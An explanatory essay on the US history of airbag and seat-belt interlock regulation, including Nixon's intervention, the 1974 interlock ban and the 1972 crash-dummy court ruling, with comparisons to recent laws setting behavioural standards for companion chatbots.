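# Lessons from the US fights over airbags and automatic seat belts for regulating AI behaviour

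## Passive restraints, and what an AI behavioural standard is

A passive restraint protects someone in a car crash without that person having to do anything. Examples are the airbag and the automatic seat belt, which closes around the occupant when the door shuts. In 1969 the US government set out to make carmakers install passive restraints, because most Americans did not fasten the ordinary belts already in their cars. Congress did not write an airbag requirement into law until 1991. An AI behavioural standard is a rule that makes artificial intelligence products, chiefly chatbots, behave in particular ways towards the people who use them. Legislators now face the related question of whether to adopt such rules.

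### The second collision

In the first half of the twentieth century, Americans tried to make driving safer by improving roads and encouraging drivers to be more careful. The usual view was that drivers caused nearly every accident and that cars were as safe as their makers could build them. A few doctors and engineers instead studied what happened to the body in a crash. When a car hits a wall it stops, but the people inside keep moving until they hit the steering wheel, the windshield, a door or the ground outside. Two public-health physicians, James Goddard and William Haddon, wrote about this "second collision" in 1962. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, suggests they may have coined the phrase. Whatever causes a crash, the second collision is what injures people, so a designer can prevent injuries even when nobody can prevent the crash.

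There was already evidence for this. In 1952 a research project at Cornell Medical School and the Indiana State Police reported that most fatal rural crashes involved people being thrown out of the car, and that doors, steering assemblies and windshields killed most of those who stayed in. Hugh De Haven, who led the Cornell work, began by wondering how he had survived a plane crash in the First World War. He found that the body can take enormous forces if they are brief and spread out. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, tested the idea on himself. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) reports that he stopped from 632 mph in 1.4 seconds, properly strapped in, with no permanent injury. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon concluded that a substantial majority of the people who died in cars would have lived if the cars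 had packaged them properly.

### Protection that needs no action

Haddon worked for the New York State Health Department before President Johnson chose him in 1966 to head the new federal agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). He brought a rule of thumb from disease control that measures work much better when they do not depend on the public's continued cooperation. Baker and Haddon give the example of drinking water. Purifying a city's supply protects everyone, while telling people to boil their own water protects only those who remember to do it.

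Drivers have to decide to wear a seat belt on every trip, whereas an airbag works without any decision. A sensor detects the crash, and gas fills the driver's bag to about 2.3 cubic feet in thirty milliseconds, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*. Over the next forty-five milliseconds, the driver's body pushes the gas out through vents, which absorbs the energy. Engineers now treat the airbag as a supplement to seat belts, but around 1970 both NHTSA and General Motors expected it to replace them.

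The CDC, the US public-health agency, cites an estimate that vehicle safety standards that grew out of Haddon's approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. This is good evidence for redesigning cars but weaker evidence for passive protection, because the standards include seat belts, which only work when people buckle them. Haddon was flexible about passive protection. He required shoulder belts in 1967 because nothing passive was ready, and in 1968 he warned against forcing airbags into cars before anyone had fully evaluated them.

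### The 1966 Act and its three tests

U.S. road deaths rose from about 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966. The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, enacted that September, ordered the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles. Each standard had to be "practicable" (makers had to be able to meet it in practice), address a real safety need, and be "stated in objective terms". Current law keeps these requirements almost word for word in *49 USC 30111*.

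The House committee took "practicable" to cover economics as well as technical ability. The Senate committee wrote that safety should be the overriding consideration, though it expected officials to weigh cost, feasibility and the time makers needed. Carmakers and safety advocates could each find support in these statements. The objectivity requirement also matters a good deal in practice, because a maker has to be able to run a test, get a number and know whether the car passes.

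Congress also barred states from keeping a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard already covered. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. But Congress added that meeting a federal standard would not exempt anyone from liability under common law, so injured people could still try to sue.

The people pushing for the law shared Haddon's preference for passive protection, but Albaum finds no clear trace of it in the legislative history. Congress also did not plainly authorise the agency to demand technology that did not yet exist. Within four years, NHTSA would try to require passive protection and to demand technology that had yet to be developed.

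### Setting a result, or naming a device

The Act defined a safety standard as a minimum standard of *performance*. Such a standard sets a result to reach in a test and lets the manufacturer choose how to reach it, whereas a design standard names the part to install. Carmakers and their critics both liked the performance approach, which promised safety without having federal officials design cars.

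It proved hard to stick to. The first version of Standard 208, the federal standard on protecting people in a crash, required carmakers to install lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats and lap belts elsewhere. NHTSA admitted that this was a design standard and explained that there was not yet enough medical and engineering research to specify the forces a restraint should apply to the body.

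The passive-restraint rules that followed took the proper form. NHTSA described a crash, such as a 30 mph frontal impact into a fixed barrier, and set limits on what instruments in a test dummy could register. Makers could meet those limits however they liked. Nissan worked on a falling net and a Firestone subsidiary on a blanket that deployed itself, while Volkswagen developed a self-fastening belt with a padded knee bolster. Still, everyone involved understood that the argument was about airbags, and NHTSA had titled its first notice on the subject, in 1969, "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems".

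### Regulating the maker or the user

Seat belts also raised the question of whether to regulate the company that builds the car or the person who sits in it. A separate 1966 law dealt with drivers and left the rules of the road to the states, under federal guidance. One reason to start with the manufacturers was that there were far fewer of them than drivers. Americans had 79 million registered cars in 1965, and three companies dominated their manufacture. In 1941, the writer Arthur Stevens had argued that it would be easier to teach auto executives to fix their designs than to teach the masses to drive safely.

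Regulating the user can work, though. The Australian state of Victoria passed a belt-use law in December 1970, with fines for not buckling up, and observed use rose to 75% in metropolitan areas. Deaths of car occupants there fell 24% in the first nine months from the same period a year earlier. Douglas Toms, who ran NHTSA, had said in 1970 that he did not think any American legislature would pass such a law.

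### Effectiveness multiplied by use

Most Americans did not wear seat belts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund and that Haddon led after leaving government, watched more than 4,000 drivers of 1968–1971 cars without their noticing. It found that 16% wore lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9% in small cities. In 1969 NHTSA reported higher lap belt use, with a third of motorists saying they wore the belts and visual checks finding that a fifth did. Shoulder belt use was lower, at about 4% by Toms's estimate.

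Advertisements and warnings did little to increase seat belt use. The Institute showed belt advertisements to half of 13,000 cable-television subscribers in one city, at the intensity of a major campaign. It found no significant difference in belt use between them and the other half. Belt use was 18% in cars with a warning buzzer and light, and 16% in cars without them.

Low use matters because of a simple sum. The good that a safety device does across a population is roughly

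benefit = effectiveness × use

where effectiveness is the share of deaths the device would prevent if everyone used it, and use is the share of people who do. For an airbag, use is close to 100%.

In 1973, General Motors supplied numbers for the first term. Four of its engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes from 1967 to 1972 and judged what share of the dead would have survived with different equipment. They estimated 31% if everyone had worn lap and shoulder belts, 17% with lap belts only, 18% with airbags alone, and 29% with airbags plus lap belts.

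On these figures, a lap-and-shoulder belt protects people who wear it much better than an airbag does. But belts save more lives than airbags alone only if more than about 58% of people wear them (18 ÷ 31). The Institute's survey of 2,246 drivers in cars with the buzzer and light found 8% wearing both belts, and at that rate belts save about 2.5% of those who would otherwise die. Another 19% wore only the lap belt. Including them raises the total to about 5.7%, less than a third of what the panel expected from airbags.

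| Share of people who wear the belts provided | Saved by lap and shoulder belts | Saved by airbags alone | Saved by airbags plus lap belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.5% | 18% | 19% |
| 58% | 18% | 18% | 24% |
| 75% | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| 90% | 28% | 18% | 28% |
| 100% | 31% | 18% | 29% |

The last column applies the same arithmetic to a car with both devices, which does better than belts alone until about 90% of people buckle up. That makes the long fight over whether to choose belts or airbags look slightly odd. The reasons for it included cost and disagreement about whether people would wear belts. Ford told NHTSA in 1970 that belt use could reach 60%, and that belts would then do about as much good as airbags. The GM figures from three years later give almost the same break-even point, so Ford's arithmetic was fine. The open question was whether Americans would ever buckle up at that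 rate.

The 58% may be too low, because the calculation assumes that people who wear belts are as likely to have a fatal crash as people who don't. Baker and Haddon report that between half and three-quarters of drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking. If drunk drivers buckle up less than sober ones, belts save fewer people than the calculation suggests and the break-even point is higher.

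John Trees, an actuary at Allstate, also challenged the panel's estimates. He told a Senate committee in August 1973 that nobody had shown the jury method to be reliable and that the sample was biased. About half the cases came from Department of Transportation reports that the department itself had called biased. The rest came from a GM insurance subsidiary that covered physical damage to cars but not liability, so its files contained too many single-car crashes, which tend to be more severe. Severity alone might lower every estimate and leave the ratio between them about the same. But if those crashes also included more rollovers, where airbags do little and belts help, the sample would have made airbags look worse than they were.

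Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Allstate was campaigning for airbags, and GM cited its studies when it asked the government to postpone the passive-restraint requirement indefinitely. Albaum, whose history records the exchange, had been an officer of an insurer that supported airbags. The panel's numbers are best read as informed guesses made before there was much crash experience with airbags. Even if those numbers are wrong, a good device can still do less good than a worse one that people actually use.

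### Standard 208, 1967 to 1998

- **January 1967:** NHTSA issues the first Standard 208, a seat-belt requirement for 1968 cars.
- **July 1969:** NHTSA gives notice that it may require passive restraints by January 1972.
- **November 1970:** It issues the first passive-restraint rule, for front seats from July 1973. In March 1971 it moves the date to August 1973.
- **October 1971:** It proposes a delay to August 1975, with the ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting until the front belts are fastened, as an alternative in the meantime.
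- **December 1972:** A federal appeals court rejects the test dummy.
- **October 1974:** Congress forbids NHTSA to require the interlock.
- **1977:** The Department of Transportation issues a new passive-restraint rule, to begin with cars built from September 1981.
- **1981:** NHTSA repeals it.
- **1983:** The Supreme Court holds the repeal unlawful.
- **July 1984:** The department adopts another rule, and NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) sets out its expected effects. It calls for passive restraints in all cars by model year 1990.
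- **1991:** Congress turns the requirement into an airbag mandate, as Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, recounts.
- **1998:** The mandate covers all new cars and light trucks, the end point in Kratzke (1995), in *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208*.

### What counts as an AI behavioural standard

An AI behavioural standard is a legal requirement about what an AI system must or must not do when people use it. Recent laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human-like relationship with the user, contain clear examples. Under California's law, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Operators must also have a protocol for keeping the chatbot from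 producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who seem at risk to a crisis service. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes a statute that bars companion chatbots from simulating romantic interest in a user whom the operator knows or has reason to believe is a minor, and from role-playing romances between adults and minors.

The definition leaves out rules on reporting, security and training. California also requires operators to publish details of their suicide protocol, but that duty falls outside the definition because it governs the company's conduct and does not directly affect what the chatbot tells a user.

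The vocabulary from cars fits these rules fairly well. All of them regulate the maker or operator, not the user. The disclosure rule is close to a design standard, since it names the feature to build in. The suicide rule mixes a result (no harmful content) with a prescribed means (the referral). The rules also differ in how much they depend on the user's actions. Like a manual seat belt, a notice helps only people who use it, in this case by reading it and acting on it. A ban on romantic role-play can protect a teenager who takes no precautions, as long as the operator can tell that the user is a teenager.

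People compare the two fields because their politics look similar. A few companies make a product that much of the public uses, some users come to harm, and legislators have to decide how far to change a product that many users may prefer as it is. The makers have a strong interest in what the rules say. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, all of which require disclosure. In October 2026, New York banned a range of chatbot behaviours with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been trying to get safety rules written to exempt some of their main products.

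## The seat-belt ignition interlock, 1971 to 1974

In the autumn of 1973, Americans began buying cars with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The interlock roughly doubled belt use, but about fourteen months after it arrived, Congress stopped NHTSA from requiring it. The device had come out of bargaining over airbags, and hardly anyone involved had wanted it for its own sake.

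### A rule, a meeting and a delay

On 10 March 1971 NHTSA issued a fuller version of its passive-restraint rule. From August 1973 carmakers would have to either protect every occupant passively in every kind of 30 mph crash, or protect only front-seat occupants passively, and only in head-on crashes. If they chose the second option, they would also have to fit lap belts at every seat and a warning for unbelted people in front. From August 1975 only the first option would be allowed. Chrysler replied that it could not meet the dates and did not know when it could. It joined Ford and American Motors in asking a federal appeals court to review the rule. General Motors was the most sympathetic carmaker, but it also wanted changes to the tests.

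The industry could also appeal to the White House, which was already leaning towards the carmakers before the meeting with Ford. On 21 April Peter Flanigan, an aide to President Nixon, warned in a memo that people might think Nixon had "sold out" if he met the carmakers and then decided in their favour. The memo is among the papers in Frontline's *Nixon & Detroit* (2002). The next day another aide, Ken Cole, drafted talking points for Nixon's meeting with John Volpe, the transportation secretary, who supported the rule. Cole advised Nixon to tell Volpe that the department needed "an agreement with the industry" before it issued any regulation.

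Henry Ford II, the company's chairman, and Lee Iacocca, its president, met Nixon in the Oval Office on 27 April. Nixon secretly recorded the conversation, and archivists later transcribed it under a court order, according to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*. Nixon began by calling his views "extremely pro-business". Ford warned that federal requirements could add as much as $700 or $800 to the price of a car by 1975.

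Iacocca did most of the talking. In the transcript from Frontline's *Rollover*, he called shoulder harnesses and headrests "complete wastes of money". He complained that Douglas Toms, the head of NHTSA, put the cost of further safety equipment at $50 a car when it was really $250. He also told Nixon that the regulation required the airbag, which was not quite right, since carmakers could pass the crash test however they liked. Nixon promised to look into "the air bag thing".

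Three days later John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic affairs adviser, telephoned Volpe to say that the president wanted the order suspended. Volpe predicted an "avalanche" of protest in the newspapers. Ehrlichman answered that the carmakers were "basically our friends". Volpe called the decision a mistake but said he would comply. On 12 May he wrote to Nixon by hand, asking for a chance to argue his case and suggesting that Nixon talk to Ed Cole, GM's president, who took a different view from Henry Ford. The next day Nixon saw GM's chairman, James Roche, who disliked airbags. Albaum reports that Nixon then told Volpe he would not reverse the decision.

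The Department of Transportation expected airbags to cost buyers $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year by 1976. By the tenth year, with nearly every car equipped, it expected them to prevent 5,500 deaths and 200,000 disabling injuries annually. In 1972 NHTSA valued the average road death at $200,700 and the average injury at $7,300, which makes the tenth-year benefit about $2.6 billion, more than the expected cost. Iacocca told Nixon that every $100 added to the price of a car came to $1 billion a year. At his own figure of $250 a car, the cost would be $2.5 billion, roughly equal to the benefit. All of these inputs were uncertain because almost nobody had yet crashed in a car with an airbag, but the rule was not obviously a bad bargain. Nixon's reaction to the briefing paper that described it was "let's not go crazy on this".

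Over the summer the department negotiated with the companies. Volpe reported in August that Ford and Chrysler wanted permission to use ordinary belts with interlocks. The two companies expected to prove that this system would save as many lives as passive restraints, so that the airbag requirement would eventually be dropped. The department did not believe them. In September Flanigan personally checked the compromise with the heads of the four big carmakers, who called it "very reasonable". He told Nixon that, "for political purposes", they would say in public that they had wanted a later date.

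NHTSA published the result on 1 October 1971 and formally adopted it in February 1972. A carmaker could delay installing passive restraints until August 1975 if it fitted belts with an ignition interlock from August 1973.

### What the documents do and do not prove

The evidence that Nixon ordered the delay is very strong. It includes the tape, the transcript of Ehrlichman's call, Volpe's letter and Ehrlichman's later sworn testimony. Ehrlichman also wrote to another aide, Charles Colson, that the carmakers should know the president "in fact ordered the reconsideration". He later testified that Nixon wanted Colson to ask Ford's people for a political contribution. Mother Jones' *ultimate fix* (1977) reported that Henry Ford II gave nearly $50,000 to Nixon's re-election campaign. Together the request and the gift look suspicious, but they do not prove that Nixon ordered the delay in return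 for money.

The origin of the interlock is much less clear. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and Representative John Moss of California said that Ehrlichman had ordered the department to accept it. Nader relied on an interview with Toms, but Albaum checked the quotation and found that Toms had confirmed only the delay. Neither Ford executive mentions an interlock in the intelligible part of the tape, and no other document connects the White House with the suggestion.

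Peugeot, Renault, the belt maker Takata and the American Safety Belt Council all raised the idea of an interlock with NHTSA in 1970. Ford then promoted it repeatedly in 1971, including in a newspaper advertisement that June. Albaum thinks the interlock emerged from the negotiations as a way to delay passive restraints, which seems the most likely account. Flanigan did describe the interlock to Nixon in September, so Nixon approved a package that contained it.

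### A device nobody had tested

NHTSA cited no research on the interlock when it proposed the option, because none existed. Toms later said the choice was a way to give the manufacturers their delay while doing something that seemed likely to raise belt use.

Several carmakers then objected to the interlock, the alternative that had given them two more years. Volvo pointed out that nobody had shown an interlock to work better than a well-designed warning. GM and Chrysler worried that it would be unreliable. In 1973 they petitioned NHTSA to drop it, as did American Motors and Fiat, and a federal advisory committee on vehicle safety also opposed it. Ford made no official objection but was nervous about how the press and public would react. NHTSA answered that these fears were speculative and that quality control was the manufacturers' job. The manufacturers were responsible for faulty parts,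 but that would not protect the rule if the parts failed.

The first real test came in April 1973, four months before the requirement took effect, when researchers working for NHTSA put different systems into rental cars and recorded how often drivers buckled up. *Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board review of technologies for increasing belt use, reports the results. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, 51% and 49% in cars with two kinds of buzzer-and-light reminder, and 56% in cars with the interlock. The difference between the interlock and the buzzers was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

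This study overstated how well a device would work if owners could get round it, because people seldom tamper with a rental car. A buzzer appeared to do nearly as well as the interlock, which at face value was an argument against the interlock, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found almost no effect from the buzzer and light when people drove their own cars. The study also contained a warning that many owners would try to get round such a device.

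Designers tried to make the interlock harder to defeat than the earlier buzzer, which drivers had silenced by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them or by tying a knot in it. The Detroit Bureau describes a system with one sensor in the seat and another in the belt retractor. A simple logic unit let the engine start only if someone first sat down and then latched the belt or pulled it more than four inches out of its stowed position. If someone unbuckled on the road, a warning sounded. Each front outer seat had its own sensors, so the device had more parts that could fail, at a time when car electronics were primitive.

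### It raised belt use

Several organisations counted belts in the new cars. These are the main results, as Albaum and the Transportation Research Board report them.

| Who counted | Drivers or cars observed | Belt use with the interlock | Belt use with the buzzer and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | 606 city drivers with the interlock, 2,246 with the buzzer | 44% lap and shoulder, 9% lap only | 8% lap and shoulder, 19% lap only |
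| Leon Robertson, 1975 | Drivers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas | 48% lap and shoulder, 11% lap only | 7% lap and shoulder, 21% lap only |
| General Motors | 1,715 drivers around Detroit | 55% shoulder belt | not counted |
| Ford | 713 drivers in seven metropolitan areas | 63% lap and shoulder | not counted |
| NHTSA, 1976 | Cars in 19 cities | about 67% any belt | about 28% any belt |

Ford's figure is probably too high, because its researchers observed owners who had accepted invitations to discuss their new cars in the first two months of the model year. Still, every count found higher belt use in cars with the interlock, including counts by organisations that had no reason to exaggerate its effect.

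Some of the rise in shoulder-belt use in Robertson's figures, from 7% to 48%, may have come from a better belt. In the rental study, the version built to the interlock standard had a shoulder strap permanently joined to the lap belt, with a reel that let the wearer move. The older system had a separate shoulder strap that people had to attach. The new design is a weaker explanation for the rise in people wearing any belt, from 28% to 59%.

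Together, the GM engineers' estimates of effectiveness and the Insurance Institute's figures for use roughly suggest that belts with an interlock would save about 15% of those who would otherwise die, against 5.7% for belts with a buzzer and 18% for airbags alone. So the interlock brought belts most of the way to the airbag's expected benefit, using equipment that was already in the car. The Highway Safety Research Institute at the University of Michigan studied crashes serious enough for a tow truck and found full belt use ten times as high in 1974 cars as in 1973 cars. Belted people in the 1974 cars also had a greater reduction in severe injuries.

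NHTSA's 1976 survey found that belt use fell as owners disconnected the interlock or found ways round it. The Transportation Research Board concluded that these drivers never got into the habit of buckling up. Under a permanent requirement, belt use might therefore have settled well below the early counts, but the ban came too soon for anyone to find out.

### The anger

Complaints started almost as soon as the cars reached the showrooms. By 19 October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, and it estimated that over 98% of them were hostile. The writers called it cumbersome, inconvenient and an infringement of their rights. Dealers said it was costing them sales. Ed Bobit, who edited a magazine for fleet managers, wrote that month of the largest batch of complaints since carmakers dropped the front vent window. In *Screw Nader*, Bobit (1973) expected fleet managers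 to blame the consumer movement. Yet the interlock was a compromise that safety advocates had opposed, and Nader had attacked the delay that allowed it.

Newspapers were full of stories about cars that would not start. Many owners had the interlock disabled, often with help from a garage, and sellers offered devices to defeat it. NHTSA could do little about owners because its standards applied only to new vehicles, as its lawyer Dyson (1974) explained in *FMVSS Interpretation* to a congressman whose constituent had asked about modifying the system. In April, Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, replied to an inquiry about another constituent who had been offered a defeat device.

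It is hard to say how widespread the anger was. In April 1974 the New York Times reported that new-car owners almost universally disliked the interlock. But when the Insurance Institute surveyed drivers of 1974 cars, at least 29% listed it among the features they liked least. That is a large share for one component, though well short of everybody, and a determined minority can send a lot of mail.

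On 12 August 1974 the House of Representatives took up a bill on vehicle defects and school buses. Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, proposed an amendment to ban the interlock and every belt warning except a light. Members told stories of stranded motorists and spoke about freedom of choice. Moss led the opposition but made little effort to save the interlock, which he described as the product of Nixon's intervention. He worried more about another part of the amendment, which would have required any later standard on protecting occupants to let carmakers offer belts instead of passive restraints. That would have ended any prospect of an airbag requirement. The House passed the amendment by 339 votes to 49.

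Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the volume and vehemence of letters from constituents had impressed members, and that few seemed to realise the amendment would also hurt airbags. Wyman certainly did, since he told the House that he did not want buyers to pay an extra $200 to $300 a car, the industry's estimate for airbags. Some unnamed congressional staff told Mother Jones that Ford had written the amendment, but this remains an allegation. Ford's Iacocca and GM's chairman, Richard Gerstenberg, both publicly called for an end to the interlock and to other safety and pollution rules, arguing that this would hold down prices.

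The fight then moved to airbags. Claude Brinegar, who had succeeded Volpe, objected to Congress writing safety standards itself. Allstate ran newspaper advertisements about a doctor who believed airbags had saved him and his wife. In September the Senate voted 64 to 21 to outlaw interlocks and to require congressional approval for any restraint other than a belt. The sponsors then withdrew the motion because they had attached it to the wrong bill, but the vote had shown that most senators supported it. A committee of both houses settled the final text.

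President Gerald Ford signed the bill in late October. In his statement (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974 (2)*, 1974), he called the interlock "intensely unpopular" and an "unacceptable governmental intrusion". He also urged everyone to wear seat belts.

### What went with it

The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way of meeting a standard. The same ban covered any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

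The law also restricted airbags, even though they had not stranded any drivers. NHTSA could still issue a standard that let carmakers choose between belts and something else. To require anything other than belts, it first had to hold a hearing at which any member of Congress could speak. It then had to send the standard to Congress and wait 60 days of session, during which the two houses could block it by passing a resolution. Once one such standard had survived the 60 days, later ones would not have to go through this process.

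The Justice Department doubted that such a veto was constitutional and had consistently objected to vetoes of this type, according to the White House file on the bill in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974 (1)* (1974). The Department of Transportation still recommended signing. It called the section on restraints "the most favorable compromise that was attainable" and noted that the negotiators had considered letting one house of Congress block a standard. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, disliked the section but thought the rest of the bill outweighed it.

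The law also required makers to repair safety defects free of charge. It gave NHTSA the power to issue subpoenas and required any manufacturer that opposed a standard because of its cost to hand over the cost figures. Dealers and garages could no longer remove required safety equipment from used cars, but the law made an exception for interlocks and belt buzzers, so a mechanic could disconnect an existing interlock without breaking the new rule.

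Later in 1974, within months of removing the interlock and giving itself a veto over airbag requirements, Congress abolished grants that encouraged states to pass the kind of belt-use law that had worked in Victoria. It had authorized the grants the year before, allowing NHTSA to increase a state's highway safety money by up to 25% if the state passed a belt-use law. NHTSA had drawn up a scale of payments, with the full 25% for states that required every occupant to use every available belt.

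Only a reminder light and chime remained in the car, lasting four to eight seconds. NHTSA tested the reminder in 818 rental cars at Phoenix airport and found 13.1% of drivers wearing lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder. Thirty years later, the time limit was still in force, and the Transportation Research Board reported that it could find no scientific basis for it.

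NHTSA proposed a new passive-restraint rule in March 1974 but cited the interlock debate as a reason to delay the final decision. Albaum thinks the public reaction affected airbag regulation for another ten years. That influence cannot be separated from the influence of the industry's opposition, which was already strong before drivers encountered the interlock.

### Did Congress get more mail than over Watergate?

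Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor and co-author of a history of auto safety regulation, said that Congress got more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre". On that night, 20 October 1973, Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor fired and the attorney general resigned. Roos (2020), in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire*, quotes Mashaw but gives no count of letters on either subject. Mashaw's statement is the best source for the popular story that the interlock angered Americans more than Watergate did, but it covers only letters to Congress and one event in the scandal. The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011) puts a version of the popular story in its headline.

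The claim could be true, particularly if it compares a year of letters about cars with a few weeks of letters about the firing. But the only count in Albaum's detailed history is of 400 letters that NHTSA, not Congress, had received by the day before the firing. Time confirms that members of Congress received a lot of angry mail. Until someone produces both totals, the comparison with the firing is an anecdote, and the comparison with the whole Watergate scandal has even less support.

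### Reminders and impaired drivers since 2012

Congress relaxed the ban in 2012. It removed the eight-second limit on audible warnings and allowed NHTSA to accept an interlock as one way of meeting a standard, though NHTSA still could not require one. It also told the agency to work on reminders for rear seats. NHTSA issued the resulting rule in January 2025, requiring more persistent warnings for front seats and new ones for rear seats. As first issued, the rule applied to front seats from September 2026 and rear seats from September 2027. When it was issued, many carmakers had long been fitting reminders that went beyond the old minimum, and most Americans already wore belts.

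The closer parallel to the interlock is Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law, which ordered NHTSA to write a standard for technology that detects an impaired driver and can "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The system may measure blood alcohol, monitor how the person drives, or both. It must work passively, so a sober driver should not have to blow into a tube or press anything. Congress cited an estimate that such technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

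Opponents call it a "kill switch", and some have suggested that the government or the police could use it to turn off a car remotely. The law does not provide for that, and the decision would rest with equipment in the vehicle. The name is still partly accurate, because Congress did ask for a system that can stop a car from being driven. In November 2023 the House rejected, by 229 votes to 201, an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to deny funding for the requirement. It rejected another attempt by a wider margin in January 2026.

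NHTSA has moved slowly. In January 2024 it published an advance notice that asked for evidence about the available technology but did not propose a standard. It then missed the original deadline of November 2024 for a final rule. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, if a standard cannot yet meet the usual legal tests, including practicability. Carmakers would then get two to three years to comply. In 1971, by contrast, the government put the interlock into a rule before running its one small trial. The present delay does real harm if the estimate of lives saved is even roughly right, but a repeat of 1974 would also do harm.

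### What drivers objected to

The complaints from 1973 and 1974 suggest why the interlock provoked so much more anger than other safety equipment. It stopped people from using their cars, even if they only wanted to let the engine idle or move a few feet up the driveway. It affected every driver on every trip, including those who had always worn a belt, who gained nothing from the compulsion but still depended on the sensors. When a sensor failed, the driver knew at once what had gone wrong and whom to blame, but nobody could identify a particular trip on which the interlock had saved a life.

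Congress banned the long buzzer as well as the interlock, so the backlash cannot have been only about cars that would not start. A second article in Time joked that future historians would marvel at the fury over "loud buzzing sounds". Annoyance was part of the reason, though the buzzer may also have been unpopular because it was installed alongside the interlock.

People could dislike the interlock and still support safety rules. In a 1978 national survey for NHTSA, respondents preferred, by two to one, that the government require automatic crash protection rather than force them to buckle up through technology or fines. Few had ever used a passive restraint, so they were comparing a known irritation with protection they had only been promised. Even so, they distinguished between automatic protection and forced belt use, which Congress had lumped together in 1974 when it put restrictions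 on airbags in the same section as the ban on interlocks.

Impaired-driving technology could fall on either side of that distinction. If it works well, a sober driver will never notice it. But if it wrongly stopped a sober driver once in every thousand trips, someone who drives three times a day would be stranded about once a year and would probably complain to Congress.

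## The 1972 ruling on crash dummies and the testing of AI behaviour

On 5 December 1972, while carmakers were preparing the interlock for the next year's models, a federal appeals court ruled on the passive-restraint requirement itself. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers had asked the court to strike it down. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit agreed with NHTSA on nearly every point but sent the rule back because two laboratories could follow the instructions for building a crash dummy and get different results. Anyone who tests how a chatbot behaves will run into a version of the same problem.

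### The power to demand new technology

Judge John Peck, who wrote the court's opinion, rejected the manufacturers' argument that NHTSA could only require devices that were ready to install. Congress had expected the agency to consider whether the industry was technologically able to meet a standard, which would be pointless if every standard had to rely on existing devices. In 1966 the carmakers' trade association had also asked for wording that would tie standards to the industry's pace of innovation, and the House committee had refused. NHTSA could therefore make companies spend more on developing safety technology than they would have chosen to, but it could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business.

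All three judges accepted this, which gave NHTSA a power that the 1966 Act had not explicitly granted. They also accepted the agency's preference for passive restraints over belts, because each worked better in some crashes and few people wore belts. But they told NHTSA to reconsider how the rule treated convertibles, because soft-top cars could not pass the rollover test.

### A dummy with an unspecified neck

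The dummy carried instruments in its head, chest and upper legs. The chest's deceleration could not exceed 60 times the force of gravity, except for very brief peaks. The load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. For the head, NHTSA set a maximum of 1,000 on an index that combined the severity and duration of the deceleration.

These limits were precise, but the specification for the dummy was loose. NHTSA had borrowed it from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which had written it for a research tool. It allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The head had to be "geometrically similar" to a human one and have a pliable covering, but the specification didn't state how thick the covering should be. Two dummies that met the specification could record very different decelerations in the chest. A subcommittee of the society had warned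 in 1971 that the document was only a guide.

Peck held that a test was objective, as the Act required, if it gave identical results under exactly duplicated conditions, a rational procedure could show compliance, and instruments, not human opinion, decided the result. He took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group supporting NHTSA in the case. The Center had complained about the dummy in its comments to the agency, but it now warned the court against letting the tail wag the dog. Peck replied that the injury limits and test procedures were the dog, and that manufacturers could attach whatever tail they liked.

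NHTSA claimed only that the dummy was the best available, not that it was fully objective. It promised not to penalise a manufacturer whose own tests showed compliance when the government's did not, if the dummies had caused the discrepancy. Peck thought this promise worthless because officials would have to judge whether they had. He concluded that the government could require companies to develop a new safety device, but not to develop the instrument for measuring it at the same time.

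Judge William Miller dissented on this point and would have upheld the rule. He thought the injury limits were the standard, and that they were objective because people could measure them. In his view, the dummy was a way of checking compliance, which the Act treated separately. He thought NHTSA only had to supply a complete specification a reasonable time before the requirement took effect, and could make the industry help develop it. Miller also objected that Peck's definition would rule out looking to see whether a dummy's arm had left the car in a rollover. Peck answered in a footnote that observation was acceptable where it left no room for disagreement.

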